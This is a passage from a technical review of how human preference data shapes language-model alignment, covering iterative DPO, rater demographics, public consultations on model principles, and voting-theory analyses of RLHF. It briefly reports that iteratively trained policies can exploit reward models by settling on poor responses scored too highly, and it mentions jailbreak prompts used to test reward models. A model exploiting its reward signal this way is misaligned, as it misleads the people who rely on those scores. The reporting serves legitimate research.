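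In the theory behind iterative DPO, each round uses two policies. The first is the best guess from all the data so far. The second, which Dong and colleagues call the enhancer, stays fairly close to the first but writes responses whose quality the data leave most uncertain. Labellers compare responses from the two. If the true reward is a weighted sum of *D* features of a response, then about *D* rounds of about *D*/ε² comparisons each will, with high probability, produce a policy within ε of the best possible one, ignoring constants and logarithms. Halving the error takes four times as many comparisons per round but no extra rounds. The guarantee covers at least one of the policies produced during these rounds, but not necessarily the last, so developers still need a separate test to choose among them.

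Nobody can calculate that uncertainty exactly for a neural network. As a practical substitute, Dong and colleagues pick the best and worst of 16 responses, reasoning that the model learns more from two very different responses than from two similar ones.

The guarantee also requires a single true reward function that generates every label through the Bradley-Terry model. Ye and colleagues drop that requirement because majority preferences can form a cycle, especially when the feedback comes from diverse groups. They seek a policy that no other policy beats, taking the KL penalty into account. In Conitzer and colleagues' example of 23 voters, X beats Y by one vote, Y beats Z by three and Z beats X by seven. Without the penalty, the unbeaten policy answers X with probability 3/11, Y with probability 7/11 and Z with probability 1/11, and each option wins half the votes against that mixture on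 average.

This solves the problem of cycles, but the majority still decides. If 80% of students prefer the essay answer to the grant answer, the unbeaten policy without a penalty gives the essay answer every time. Ye and colleagues also assume that the preference function stays the same from round to round. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) makes the same assumption. Its formal model of online RLHF keeps every comparison and measures each update from the original policy, the two choices that worked best for Wolf and colleagues.

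### Larger models in 2026

Wolf and colleagues' policy is very small by current standards. Gao and colleagues offer some reassurance that policy size may matter little, since their policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their peak gold scores at almost the same distance, but they tested only those two sizes.

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test at Google DeepMind, with a 9-billion-parameter Gemma policy and up to 200,000 comparisons. A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro provided the feedback in place of people. One of the paper's methods closely follows Wolf and colleagues' best design. After every 25,600 comparisons, the reward model was retrained on everything collected so far and the policy was restarted from the original. The paper reports that this kind of retraining works better than a single batch, and that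 shorter rounds increase the advantage but require more computation.

Asghari and colleagues updated both the reward model and the language model slightly after every 64 comparisons. Earlier methods of this type improved for a while and then collapsed, which the team prevented by adding a small positive constant to the training signal for every response. They also chose pairs of responses about which the reward model was uncertain. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, the full method matched the results of training on a single batch of 200,000. This tenfold saving comes from all of these changes together, so only part of it is due to using fresh outputs from the updated model. The team extrapolates that the saving would be a thousandfold at a million comparisons.

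Simply collecting more comparisons in one batch brings much smaller returns. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated Gao and colleagues' single-round design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. The gain in gold score grew roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* the KL divergence the policy may use. Going from 1,000 comparisons to 4,000, as Wolf and colleagues' accumulated dataset did, would raise the achievable gain by only about 10% on this rule. Their proof assumes that whoever picks the pairs knows nothing about which responses are good. Training in rounds breaks that assumption, because earlier comparisons shape the policy that writes the next pairs, so the limit need not apply to it.

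Repeated rounds can also make responses worse. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, analyse a loop in which the policy's outputs determine what the reward model learns next. Standard training optimises the policy for the current reward model without accounting for how the policy's outputs will change the next one. The policy can then settle on poor responses that the reward model scores too highly, and retraining on those responses can reinforce the error, which they call alignment collapse. In their small experiments, collapse was particularly likely when the reward model was too simple to represent what people wanted. They added a penalty to account for the policy's effect on the next reward model, and a 1-billion-parameter Llama model trained with it gave better responses than one trained by the standard loop.

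This seems to contradict Wolf and colleagues' finding that very small reward models still improved from round to round. But Gauthier and colleagues' analysis fits each reward model only to the current policy's outputs, while Wolf and colleagues' best runs also kept the comparisons from earlier policies, which would make it harder for one policy's exploits to dominate the data.

### One judge who never changes

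All these experiments measure success against an artificial judge. Gao and colleagues point out that this omits a second source of error, the gap between the labels people give and what they want. A labeller may pick a response that only appears to do what was asked, and a reward model that fits the labels perfectly will learn that mistake.

The gold model that judges responses in Wolf and colleagues' experiment is in effect equivalent to one person whose standard never changes. Its first-round judgments are still valid in the fourth round, which favours keeping the data from every round. The experiment's best result is therefore the one that depends most on feedback not drifting.

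A single judge also does not represent stakeholder groups separately. Asghari and colleagues' simulator learned from real human feedback, but it gives each response one score, so any disagreement among those people was lost before the first round. A gold model trained on the college assistant's pooled labels would favour the essay answer, and each round would bring the learned reward model closer to that preference.

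## Who is asked: the US and German rating study and other diverse samples

Experiments with one artificial judge cannot show whether it matters who gives the feedback. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*. They collected 27,375 ratings of model responses from 1,095 participants in the United States and Germany, then trained models on the ratings of different groups.

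Each participant rated five responses to prompts about gender, using a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" on five dimensions: toxicity, stereotypical bias, emotional awareness, sensitivity and helpfulness. The researchers drew each participant's responses at random from the same pool of 1,761, so the groups judged similar material. About three people rated each response. An uncensored 7-billion-parameter model generated the responses. The researchers sometimes told it to adopt a persona, such as an empathetic person or someone who believes in patriarchy, so the responses expressed a wide range of views.

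### How the groups' ratings differed

Ratings of the same response varied in 85.3% of cases. "Agree" and "strongly agree" count as different ratings here, so people held opposite views in fewer cases than that.

Men were less likely than women to call a response toxic. Ali and colleagues describe men's ratings as "18% less toxic", meaning that men's odds of calling a response toxic were 18% lower. If 40% of women agreed that a response was toxic, about 35% of otherwise similar men would. Black participants were more likely than White participants to call a response emotionally aware, and conservatives were more likely to do so than liberals. If 40% of White participants called a response emotionally aware, an estimated 49% of Black participants would. If 40% of liberals did, an estimated 46% of conservatives would. Participants in Germany and the United States did not differ significantly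 on any dimension.

The analysis estimated 70 effects of this kind, and seven passed the usual 5% threshold. Chance alone would produce three or four. The effects of gender and ethnicity are strong enough that chance is unlikely to explain them, but the effects of political outlook are less certain.

People in the same group also disagreed with each other. Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement among raters, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. For toxicity, it ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black participants. A few labellers therefore give only a rough idea of how their group would rate.

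The researchers aimed for a balanced sample but did not fully get one. More than half the participants called themselves liberal or rather liberal, while 19% called themselves conservative or rather conservative, and only 4% of participants were over 60. Pooling their labels would give liberals nearly three times the weight of conservatives.

### Models trained on one group's feedback

The researchers used DPO to train seven open models, with 1 billion to 14 billion parameters, on each group's ratings. They matched the number of ratings between the groups they compared. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, then scored each of the trained models' responses from 0 to 1 for toxicity and yes or no for emotional awareness.

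Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than models trained on men's. Training on liberals' ratings instead of conservatives' raised emotional awareness by 0.049, or about 5 responses in 100, and training on White participants' ratings instead of Black participants' raised it by 0.046. All three differences were statistically significant and specific to the dimension that the group had rated. For example, women's toxicity ratings had no significant effect on emotional awareness.

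These scores show that a group's feedback changes a model, but not which model serves which group better, because GPT-4o-mini applies its own standard of emotional awareness. Black participants found more of the original responses emotionally aware, so a model trained on their ratings might suit them well and still get lower scores from GPT-4o-mini. Two human experts checked 50 of the scores and agreed with about 85% of them, but no group rated the models trained on its own feedback.

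### How settings decide whose view survives

About three people rated each response, and they usually disagreed, so the researchers compared five ways of turning their ratings into training labels.

| How ratings become labels | Change in toxicity score after training |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings and round | −0.229 |
| Majority vote, with ties broken at random | −0.158 |
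| Use one rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Keep only responses with unanimous ratings | −0.039 |

The paper's headline figure is that preserving disagreement reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority voting. This compares the first and third rows, where 0.242 is 1.53 times 0.158. The gap between the two methods is 0.084 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the 53% does not mean that the responses were 53% less toxic.

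Suppose three people rate a response for toxicity, and two give it a 2 while one gives it a 5. Majority vote records a 2 and drops the 5. Averaging records a 3. The unanimity rule discards the response because the raters disagree. Keeping every rating preserves the 5 as one of three labels. If the ratings are instead 1, 3 and 5, there is no majority, so one of them is drawn at random to represent all three. With so few raters and five possible ratings, such ties must have been common, which probably explains why majority vote did little better than using a single rater.

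Keeping every rating may work better partly because it leaves more data, with 5,475 labels compared with one for each of the 1,761 responses under majority vote. But averaging also leaves one label per response, and it reduced toxicity 45% more than majority vote did. That gap of 0.071 is about twice the gap between training on women's ratings and training on men's. How developers process the ratings can therefore matter more than which of these groups gave them.

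Ali and colleagues conclude that majority voting suppresses minority perspectives. Their raw ratings support this, since majority voting deletes the dissenting label. But a toxicity score cannot show whether the people who dissented would prefer the models trained on every rating. Keeping every rating is also an aggregation rule, close to the Borda count.

The other main result is that training on five-point ratings cut toxicity by 0.242, about 22% more than the 0.198 from training on binary ratings. A three-point scale cut it by 0.225. The researchers created the binary ratings by converting the five-point ones to "agree" or "disagree" and dropping the neutral ones, so the comparison measures what the conversion lost. If someone "agrees" that one response is toxic and "strongly agrees" that another is, the five-point ratings show which one they consider worse. On the binary scale both become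 "agree", so that person no longer has any influence on the choice between the two responses.

Training on toxicity ratings alone cut toxicity by 0.243, but adding the emotional awareness ratings to the same dataset reduced the cut to 0.159. The training method made a larger difference. On the combined ratings, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that scores several responses to a prompt against each other, cut toxicity by only 0.020.

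### When the answers are too alike

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruited a more varied group of labellers than most earlier projects. Their 1,500 English-speaking participants came from many countries and included samples that matched the UK and US censuses. Participants first completed a survey about their background and the behaviour they wanted from a model. They then rated responses in conversations, many of them about values or cultural controversies, on which the researchers say disagreement is widespread. The researchers gave no guidelines on what made a response good. A pseudonymous ID links each rating to the participant's profile, and methods that train for particular groups usually need this link.

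A varied set of labellers can still produce uniform data if the answers they choose between are too similar. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) compared what people want with what models offer. They surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or help with writing, and picked one of four responses to each. One response was a model's default answer, and the researchers had prepared the other three so that two expressed opposite values and one was balanced.

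The opposites came from two dimensions that researchers use to summarise the World Values Survey. The first contrasts reason and social change with religion and tradition. The second contrasts individual autonomy ("self-expression") with economic and physical security ("survival"). In all five countries, most people's choices averaged near the middle, but a substantial share fell clearly on each side of both dimensions. Recruiting labellers by country alone would miss much of this variation. This is consistent with the lack of a country effect in Ali and colleagues' ratings.

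When 21 leading models answered the same prompts in English, nearly all their answers leaned towards secular and self-expression values. Only 41% of people's scores fell within the models' range. The rest of the people were more traditional than any of the models, more security-minded than any of them, or both.

This limits what developers can learn from comparisons, because they normally draw the candidate answers from a model at random. Sets of four answers drawn this way contained at least one traditional answer only 15% of the time, and at least one survival-minded answer 30% of the time. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would prefer a reply that draws on their faith. If all four replies are secular, they pick the best secular one, and the reward model records no difference between them and everyone else. The college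 assistant has the same problem if no candidate answer mentions the Pell Grant, because poorer students can't choose one that does.

Neither choosing words more randomly nor using more models reliably helped. In a training experiment, Zhang and colleagues took PRISM's prompts and the original answers from 21 models, and had an AI judge choose whichever answer better matched a given value. Models fine-tuned on those choices had win rates close to chance against the originals on that value. The researchers then asked a single model to write four answers at once "that represent diverse values". This technique, negatively correlated sampling, makes each kind of answer less likely to appear twice in the same set. Win rates rose to around 70–90%, and the share of sets with a traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%.

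The judge in this experiment considered only one value at a time. Real labellers also weigh length, accuracy and tone, so their choices would reflect their values less clearly. The failure with ordinary sampling is therefore the more reliable result, because even a judge with a single aim could not teach the model from answers that hardly differed.

The finding also suggests a problem for training in rounds. Anthropic used model snapshots to keep its comparisons varied, but the snapshots could differ in quality and still share the same values, as the 21 models largely did. If each round also narrows the range of answers the policy gives, later comparisons will contain fewer of the answers a minority wants, and the minority's feedback will look increasingly like the majority's.

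Zhang and colleagues used the technique to build Community Alignment, an open dataset from Meta. In the first turn of each conversation, labellers chose among three deliberately varied answers and one default. The table compares the dataset with Anthropic's 2022 data and PRISM, using Zhang and colleagues' counts.

| | Anthropic, 2022 | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
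| Labellers | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
| Records who chose what | No | Yes | Yes |
| Median comparisons per labeller | Unknown | 19 | 67 |
| Labellers per prompt | 1 | 1 | At least 10 for 2,582 prompts |

The last row matters for comparing groups because, when each prompt has only one labeller, a difference between two groups may come from the prompts they happened to judge. If ten people answer the same prompt, developers can see directly how opinion divides and apply different aggregation rules to the answers. Community Alignment's labellers also explained 44% of their choices in writing. Only 2,215 of the dataset's 3,603 labellers belong to the subsets balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, so a developer who pools the whole dataset loses that balance.

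### From public judgements to written principles

Some companies have asked the public about the principles a model should follow, not only about its answers. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, used Constitutional AI but let the public write the principles.

The researchers recruited 1,002 US adults to match the population by age, gender, income and region. They could not match by race because the recruiting company did not track it. They excluded people who had never heard of generative AI. Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. The researchers supplied 21 statements to start, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's own constitution. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers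 removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and requests that training could not meet, which left 275.

To choose among these, Huang and colleagues first used participants' votes to sort them into opinion groups, and found two. They then scored each statement by its "group-aware consensus":

$$\mathrm{GAC}(s) = \prod_{g \in G} P(\text{agree} \mid g, s)$$

Here *G* is the set of opinion groups, and *P* is the estimated chance that a random member of group *g* agrees with statement *s*. One group was nearly twice as large as the other, so a statement with 95% support in the larger group and 40% in the smaller would be supported by about three-quarters of all participants but score only 0.38. A statement with 86% support in both groups would score 0.74.

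Anthropic's existing constitution contained 95 distinct ideas, so the researchers took the highest-scoring public statements until they also had 95, which put the cut-off at 0.723. They merged similar statements by hand, partly to stop repeated ideas from gaining extra weight. The model trained on the public constitution showed less bias across nine social dimensions than one trained on Anthropic's, and performed equally well on language, mathematics and tests of helpfulness and harmlessness. On contentious topics, it tended to reframe the matter positively where the other model refused.

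*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a law paper, calls this approach more democratic but notes that it still involves a kind of majority rule. The scoring formula softens that rule because either opinion group can block a statement, but it does not protect minorities too small or scattered to form their own group. If one in ten people in each group objects, the statement scores 0.81 and passes easily. Adopting a principle also does not guarantee that the model follows it. Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of how closely their model followed the constitution, and *C3AI* (2025) notes that researchers had not yet investigated how closely such models follow any particular principle.

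OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. The company wanted to compare their views with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. Participants ranked four responses to each of 5 to 20 prompts and explained their rankings, without reading the Model Spec. OpenAI chose the prompts and generated three of the four responses to cover different opinions about the best answer. It then derived principles from the participants' answers.

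A reasoning model then ranked the same responses according to the Model Spec, and people agreed with it about 80% of the time. OpenAI notes that the ranking model's earlier training used data on human preferences, so it may agree with people for reasons unrelated to the document. This makes the result weaker evidence of public support for the document. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

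OpenAI turned these disagreements into proposed changes in two ways. In one, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the disagreements, drafted changes, and kept those that brought its rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher drafted changes after reading the responses, and a model checked whether participants' written reasons supported them. Unlike the automated method, the researcher noticed that people wanted the model to respond to indirect signs of suicidal intent.

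OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally, adopting some, deferring others, and setting others aside on grounds of principle or feasibility. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a short news summary, the updates covered political content. Reviewers weighed the public's preferences against safety policy, planned product changes, and risks that the survey could not reveal. They were least likely to accept changes to the highest-ranking rules. The company's staff made the final decisions, and OpenAI did not ask participants whether the proposals reflected what they had meant. It focused on preferences that participants shared and left their disagreements for later research.

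### Who sets the agenda

Both exercises face the objection that a company can consult the public and still control the result. OpenAI chose the prompts, wrote the possible answers and decided which proposals to adopt. It acknowledges that its choice of prompts shaped the feedback and that heavy automation may weaken the legitimacy of the process. Participants in the Anthropic experiment had more control over the content because they could write their own statements, but the researchers decided who could take part, which statements to remove and how many to keep. Neither exercise let participants add a different question to the agenda, such as whether the company should release the model at all.

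Huang and colleagues reply that the process can be fair even if someone has to design it, because every participant had an equal chance to contribute and vote. They think their opening statements made little difference, since only the first few voters were especially likely to see them. They also published the data and the code so outsiders could check their choices and try others. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* adds that people can read and debate a written constitution, which they cannot do with thousands of choices by anonymous workers.

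OpenAI replies that experts have to review survey results before they become rules. Participants judged single conversations, and a response that seems harmless to one person might help someone manipulate millions. They also did not have to weigh one principle against another, as when more permissive rules on erotica affect children's safety. OpenAI also released its dataset, and *Our approach to the Model Spec* lists collective alignment among the public feedback mechanisms the company is investing in.

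The need for expert review is a good reason not to adopt survey results automatically, but the company doesn't have to do the reviewing itself. An outside body could weigh the same risks, choose the questions, and require the company to give reasons when it rejects an answer. Publishing the data lets critics see how the company used its discretion, but only after it has made its decisions, and it can still ignore the criticism.

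## Pooled labels as a vote: the Borda result and its consequences

Training on pooled labels combines people's answers by an implicit rule, unlike public consultations, where the rule is explicit. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a reward model fitted to pooled labels ranks outputs in the same order as the Borda count.

### Why the scores follow the Borda count

Take one prompt with a fixed set of outputs, and let *p*(*a*, *b*) be the share of labellers who choose *a* over *b*. The Borda score of *a* is the sum of these shares over all the other outputs. The reward model predicts each share as σ(*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*)). At the minimum of the cross-entropy loss, the derivative with respect to every score is zero, which gives

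$$\sum_{b \neq a} \sigma\big(r(a) - r(b)\big) \;=\; \sum_{b \neq a} p(a,b)$$

The right-hand side is the Borda score of *a*, and the left-hand side is the total that the reward model predicts for it. The model may therefore mispredict individual pairs, but its total for each output must equal that output's Borda score.

To compare outputs, we can add ½ to both sides, as if each output were also compared with itself and won half the time. The left-hand side is now a sum over all the outputs, so it is the same increasing function of *r* for every output. An output with a higher Borda score must therefore have a higher *r*.

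The proof assumes unlimited data, a reward model that can give any output any score, and labellers who compare every pair equally often. If an output wins every comparison, its best score is infinite, but a small penalty on large scores keeps it finite without changing the order of the outputs. The proof also applies to DPO, which minimises the same loss.

### A majority's first choice can lose

Suppose 55% of labellers rank A over B over C, and 45% rank B over C over A. A is the Condorcet winner, since it beats each of the others by 55 to 45. A's Borda score is 0.55 + 0.55 = 1.10, B's is 0.45 + 1.00 = 1.45 because everyone prefers B to C, and C's is 0.45. In the fitted reward model, B's reward is about 0.53 higher than A's, and A's is about 0.99 higher than C's.

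| Comparison | Labellers who prefer the first | Reward model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 55% | 37% |
| A against C | 55% | 73% |
| B against C | 100% | 82% |

The predictions for A add up to 1.10, as the proof requires, but the first one reverses the majority preference. No scores could match all three rows, because matching the first two would require equal scores for B and C, and everyone prefers B to C. If A and B were equally likely at the start and β were 0.1, the best policy would give B about 200 times as often as A.

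Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, give a similar example in which three of five people rank blue first but the Borda count picks red, and they call the result counterintuitive. B is still a reasonable compromise, because nobody ranks it last, whereas 45% of labellers rank A last. Stronger complaints are that the reward model predicts a majority for B that does not exist, and that the developers may never have decided to prefer compromises.

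### Borda scores and average benefit

Siththaranjan and colleagues also compare the Borda count with average utility, the average benefit of an output across people. The two generally rank outputs in the same order if people's utilities differ from the average only by random noise that is independent and has the same distribution for every output.

The Borda count can disagree with average values even when majority votes agree with them. In one of the paper's examples, 60% of people value output *a* at 10 and the rest value it at 0; 90% value *b* at 3 and the rest value it at 1; and everyone values *c* at 2. The averages are 6, 2.8 and 2, and in every pair a majority prefers the output with the higher average. The Borda count still picks *b*, because *b* beats *c* 90% of the time and *a* beats *c* only 60% of the time.

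No method can always recover average utility from comparisons alone. Suppose *a* is worth 0 to each of two people, while *b* is worth 3 to one and −1 to the other, so *b* has the higher average. If *b* were worth 1 and −3 instead, both people would make the same choices, but *a* would have the higher average.

The theorem covers any hidden context, including labels that follow two different standards. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this with Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. Prompts usually show which standard applies, so the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel half the data by the opposite standard to remove that clue. They evaluated reward models on 187 pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a model into breaking its rules. The model trained on helpfulness alone preferred the harmful response 52.4% of the time, the one trained on harmlessness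 alone did so 3.7% of the time, and the one trained on both did so 25.1% of the time.

Their remedy, distributional preference learning, gives each response a distribution of scores instead of a single number. A wide distribution indicates that hidden context affects the judgement. One version ranked the harmful response higher 32.1% of the time when the researchers compared average scores, and 13.4% when they compared scores near the bottom of each distribution. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2% with both methods, two points below the ordinary model's.

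The relabelling made the context unusually hard to infer, so the effect may be smaller in ordinary data. Scoring by the bottom of the distribution also penalises every kind of disagreement, so in the college assistant's case it could lower the grant answer's score.

### Near-duplicates and the choice of pairs

Without C, A would beat B by 55 to 45. C could be B with clumsier wording, which would explain why everyone prefers B to it. Adding a slightly worse copy of B therefore makes B win, although no labeller has changed their mind. Voting theorists use the term "clones" for options that sit next to each other in everyone's ranking. Adding clones does not change the result under a clone-robust rule, but it can under the Borda count.

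Adding copies of A can reverse the result again. If the list contains nine identical versions of A and labellers choose between them at random, each version has a Borda score of 5.10 and B has 5.05.

In RLHF, the options come from the policy. If developers draw both outputs in each pair independently from the same distribution, the proof still holds, but each opponent counts in proportion to how often it appears. So if the policy often writes a certain kind of answer, comparisons with that kind of answer count more.

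Another round of training can therefore also change the winner. Suppose the policy stops writing C after the first round, so labellers compare only A with B. A reward model trained only on the new comparisons ranks A first. If the developers pool equal numbers of comparisons from the two rounds, B stays about 0.02 ahead. Wolf and colleagues found that keeping old comparisons was best with a single unchanging judge, but here the old comparisons preserve an advantage that B gained from being compared with C.

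Labellers can also exploit the rule. If the 55% who prefer A falsely reported that they preferred C to B, B's Borda score would fall to 0.90 and C's would rise to 1.00, so A would win with 1.10. They would need to coordinate and know roughly how others would vote.

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) studies rules under which nobody gains by lying. It assumes that each person's utility is a weighted sum of known features, and that the deployed model chooses between two actions at a time. Two such rules are a separate vote on each choice and random dictatorship, which follows one person picked at random. In the three-output example, random dictatorship would produce A 55% of the time and B 45%.

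### Arrow's theorem

Arrow's theorem shows that no rule for combining people's rankings of three or more options can meet all five conditions in the table. A reward model fitted to pooled labels fails the fourth.

| Arrow's condition | Reward model fitted to pooled labels |
|---|---|
| The rule accepts any combination of rankings | Holds if the model can give any output any score |
| The result is a complete and consistent ranking | Holds, because scores are numbers |
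| If everyone prefers *a* to *b*, so does the result | Holds under the conditions of the Borda proof |
| The order of *a* and *b* depends only on how people rank those two | Fails, as adding C shows |
| No single person decides every result | Holds if more than one person's labels count |

*AI Alignment and Social Choice* (Mishra, 2023) applies the theorem and a related one by Amartya Sen to RLHF. Sen's theorem shows that no procedure can accept all preferences, respect unanimity and give at least two people the right to settle some matter of their own. A single policy for all users faces this conflict if some of its behaviour affects only the person using it.

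Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, are more cautious. They argue that elections and RLHF differ in ways that affect how the classical theorems apply. One difference concerns the fourth condition, independence of irrelevant alternatives. In an election, every candidate is on the ballot, whereas a reward model must score outputs that nobody has judged. It can do so only by using people's choices between other outputs, so it could not meet the condition and still generalise.

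Voting rules also usually avoid a dictator by failing this condition. Conitzer and colleagues describe weakening it as the general lesson of research after Arrow's theorem. The theorem therefore does not show that RLHF is unusually flawed.

### Unanimous preferences that a reward model reverses

Unanimity looks like the safest of Arrow's conditions, but a reward model can violate it when its scores depend on a limited set of features. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, study scores that are weighted sums of fixed features:

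$$r(a) = \theta \cdot x_a$$

where *x*_a lists the features of output *a* and θ their weights. Real reward models have a similar final layer, although they learn the features as well as the weights.

A version of their proof uses two features, length and the number of sources. A long answer has features (2, 1), a medium one (1, 1) and a short one (0, 0). Suppose 60% of labellers prefer longer answers and 40% prefer shorter ones. The fitted model gives length a weight of about 0.27 and sources a weight of 0, which is enough to reproduce the majority's ranking.

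Now each answer also has a near-copy. The copy of the short answer is slightly shorter and has slightly more sourcing. The 60% value sources enough to prefer this copy to the original, and the 40% prefer it because it is shorter. Everyone prefers the copy, but the model scores it lower because length is the only feature with any weight. Comparing the short answer with its copy does little to correct the weights because their features are almost identical.

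Ge and colleagues prove that cross-entropy and the other usual convex losses fail in this way. These losses also violate pairwise majority consistency, which requires a model to return the majority's ranking when majority preferences form a consistent order that the model can represent.

Training only on which output the majority prefers in each pair guarantees this consistency. It cannot guarantee unanimity, because it treats a 51% majority the same as a 100% one. The researchers designed a rule that satisfies both. It starts from the Copeland rule, which ranks each option by how many others it beats in majority votes. The new rule fills the ranking from the top, choosing the option with the highest Copeland score from those the features allow at each place, and never reverses a unanimous preference.

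*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) instead expresses the requirements as constraints in linear programs. Any solution to the first satisfies unanimity and pairwise majority consistency, and any solution to the second also ranks a Condorcet winner first.

Ge and colleagues stress that their results are theoretical and that they did not try to outperform existing RLHF. A reward model that learns its own features could separate the two short answers. Experiments are needed to find out how often trained reward models reverse a unanimous preference.

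### Distortion

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure how much average utility a method can lose by learning only from comparisons. Distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility of the policy the method produces.

Suppose 55% of people value A at 0.6 and B at 0.5, and the other 45% value A at 0 and B at 1. A method that follows the majority picks A, even though its average value is 0.33, less than half of B's average of about 0.73.

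In the paper's model, each person chooses with some randomness, following their own Bradley-Terry model. Someone who barely prefers A chooses it only slightly more than half the time, so the pooled shares partly reflect strength of preference. A constant β (here not the weight of the KL penalty) measures how sharply choices follow differences in utility. When β is high, someone who only slightly prefers A still chooses it nearly every time, so the shares no longer reflect strength of preference.

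When β is large, the lowest distortion any method can guarantee is about β/2. Nash learning from human feedback, which seeks a policy that no other policy beats, achieves this. RLHF does worse, and exponentially worse when the policy may move only a limited distance from its starting point. RLHF's distortion has no upper bound unless the two outputs in each pair are drawn independently from the same distribution. Developers violate this condition when they deliberately pair contrasting outputs, as Dong, Xiong and colleagues did in iterative DPO.

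These are worst-case results, so they do not show which method is better on ordinary data. In the example of A and B, if everyone always chose the option they valued more, Nash learning without a KL penalty would also give A every time. Gölz and colleagues leave open how large RLHF's distortion is when the pairs come from the starting policy, as they usually do in a first round.

### Majority cycles

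Majority preferences can also form a cycle, as in the 23-voter example from Conitzer and colleagues. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) considers three outputs where two-thirds of labellers prefer the first to the second, two-thirds the second to the third, and two-thirds the third to the first. Matching each result requires a score difference of log 2, or 0.69. But score differences around a cycle must add up to zero, and these add up to 2.08. The best fit gives all three outputs the same score and predicts an even split in every comparison.

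Dong, Yu and Poupart cite a proof by Liu and colleagues (2025) that the chance of a cycle approaches certainty exponentially fast, and they describe this as an effect of adding annotators. The number of outputs also matters. If a very large group of people each rank three outputs at random, the chance of a cycle stays at about 9% however many more people join. With 30 outputs, which contain ten separate sets of three, the chance of at least one cycle is at least 60%, and with 150 it is about 99%. Real rankings are far from random, so these figures are a poor guide to how common cycles are in practice.

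The paper mainly argues that a reward model's features determine which cycles it can detect. If the features cannot distinguish two of the three outputs in a cycle, the model must give those two the same score, and it loses information about people's preferences. Richer features recover that information but reveal the cycle, which no set of scores can fit. The paper divides the model's error into the part due to lost information and the part due to cycles. In tests on synthetic data and three real preference datasets, the total error was often lowest with an intermediate number of features.

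This is weak evidence for using simpler reward models. A richer model could in principle reproduce the simpler model's scores without using its extra features, so adding features should not raise the lowest achievable error. In the three-output example, the total error is the same with either set of features.

### If each pair has only one label

The criticisms so far assume that developers know what share of people prefer each output. Xiao and colleagues (2025) defend RLHF by considering the data developers usually have. According to Dong, Yu and Poupart, Xiao's group proved that RLHF respects pairwise majorities and picks Condorcet winners when a single evaluator labels each comparison.

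Anthropic's 2022 data and PRISM show that that assumption is often realistic. But when each pair has only one label, the "majority" for that pair is just the one annotator who happened to label it.

If a different random labeller judges each of the three pairs in the 55–45 example, A wins both of its comparisons 30% of the time and B wins both of its own 45% of the time. In the remaining 25% of cases, each output wins once, so the labels form a cycle even though the population's majorities do not. The model may fit every label it has and still rank A, the population's Condorcet winner, below B.

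Reward models also generalise across prompts. Over thousands of similar prompts with one label each, A would beat B in about 55% of cases and B would beat C in all of them. A model that treats those prompts alike fits the original shares again, so the Borda result still applies. The defence is therefore strongest for a reward model that can distinguish between prompts and was trained on only two outputs for each, since the usual loss does favour the majority's choice for an isolated pair.

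### Losses that imitate other voting rules

Developers could change the voting rule without collecting new labels. Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest training a model to predict the share of people who prefer each output in a pair, then applying a voting rule. These shares are enough to compute the Copeland rule, but among rules that award fixed points for each place in a ranking, they are enough only for the Borda count. Counting first places, for example, requires people's full rankings.

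An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026), in *Differential Voting*, instead build the rule into the loss. One of their losses imitates the Copeland rule and the other the Kemeny rule, which picks the ranking that disagrees with the fewest individual comparisons. Let Δ be the first output's score minus the second's, and let *y* be 1 if the labeller chose the first output and −1 otherwise:

$$L_{\text{Copeland}} = -y \tanh\!\Big(\kappa\big(\sigma(\Delta/\tau) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big)\Big) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\Delta^2, \qquad L_{\text{Kemeny}} = \sigma(-y\Delta/\tau)$$

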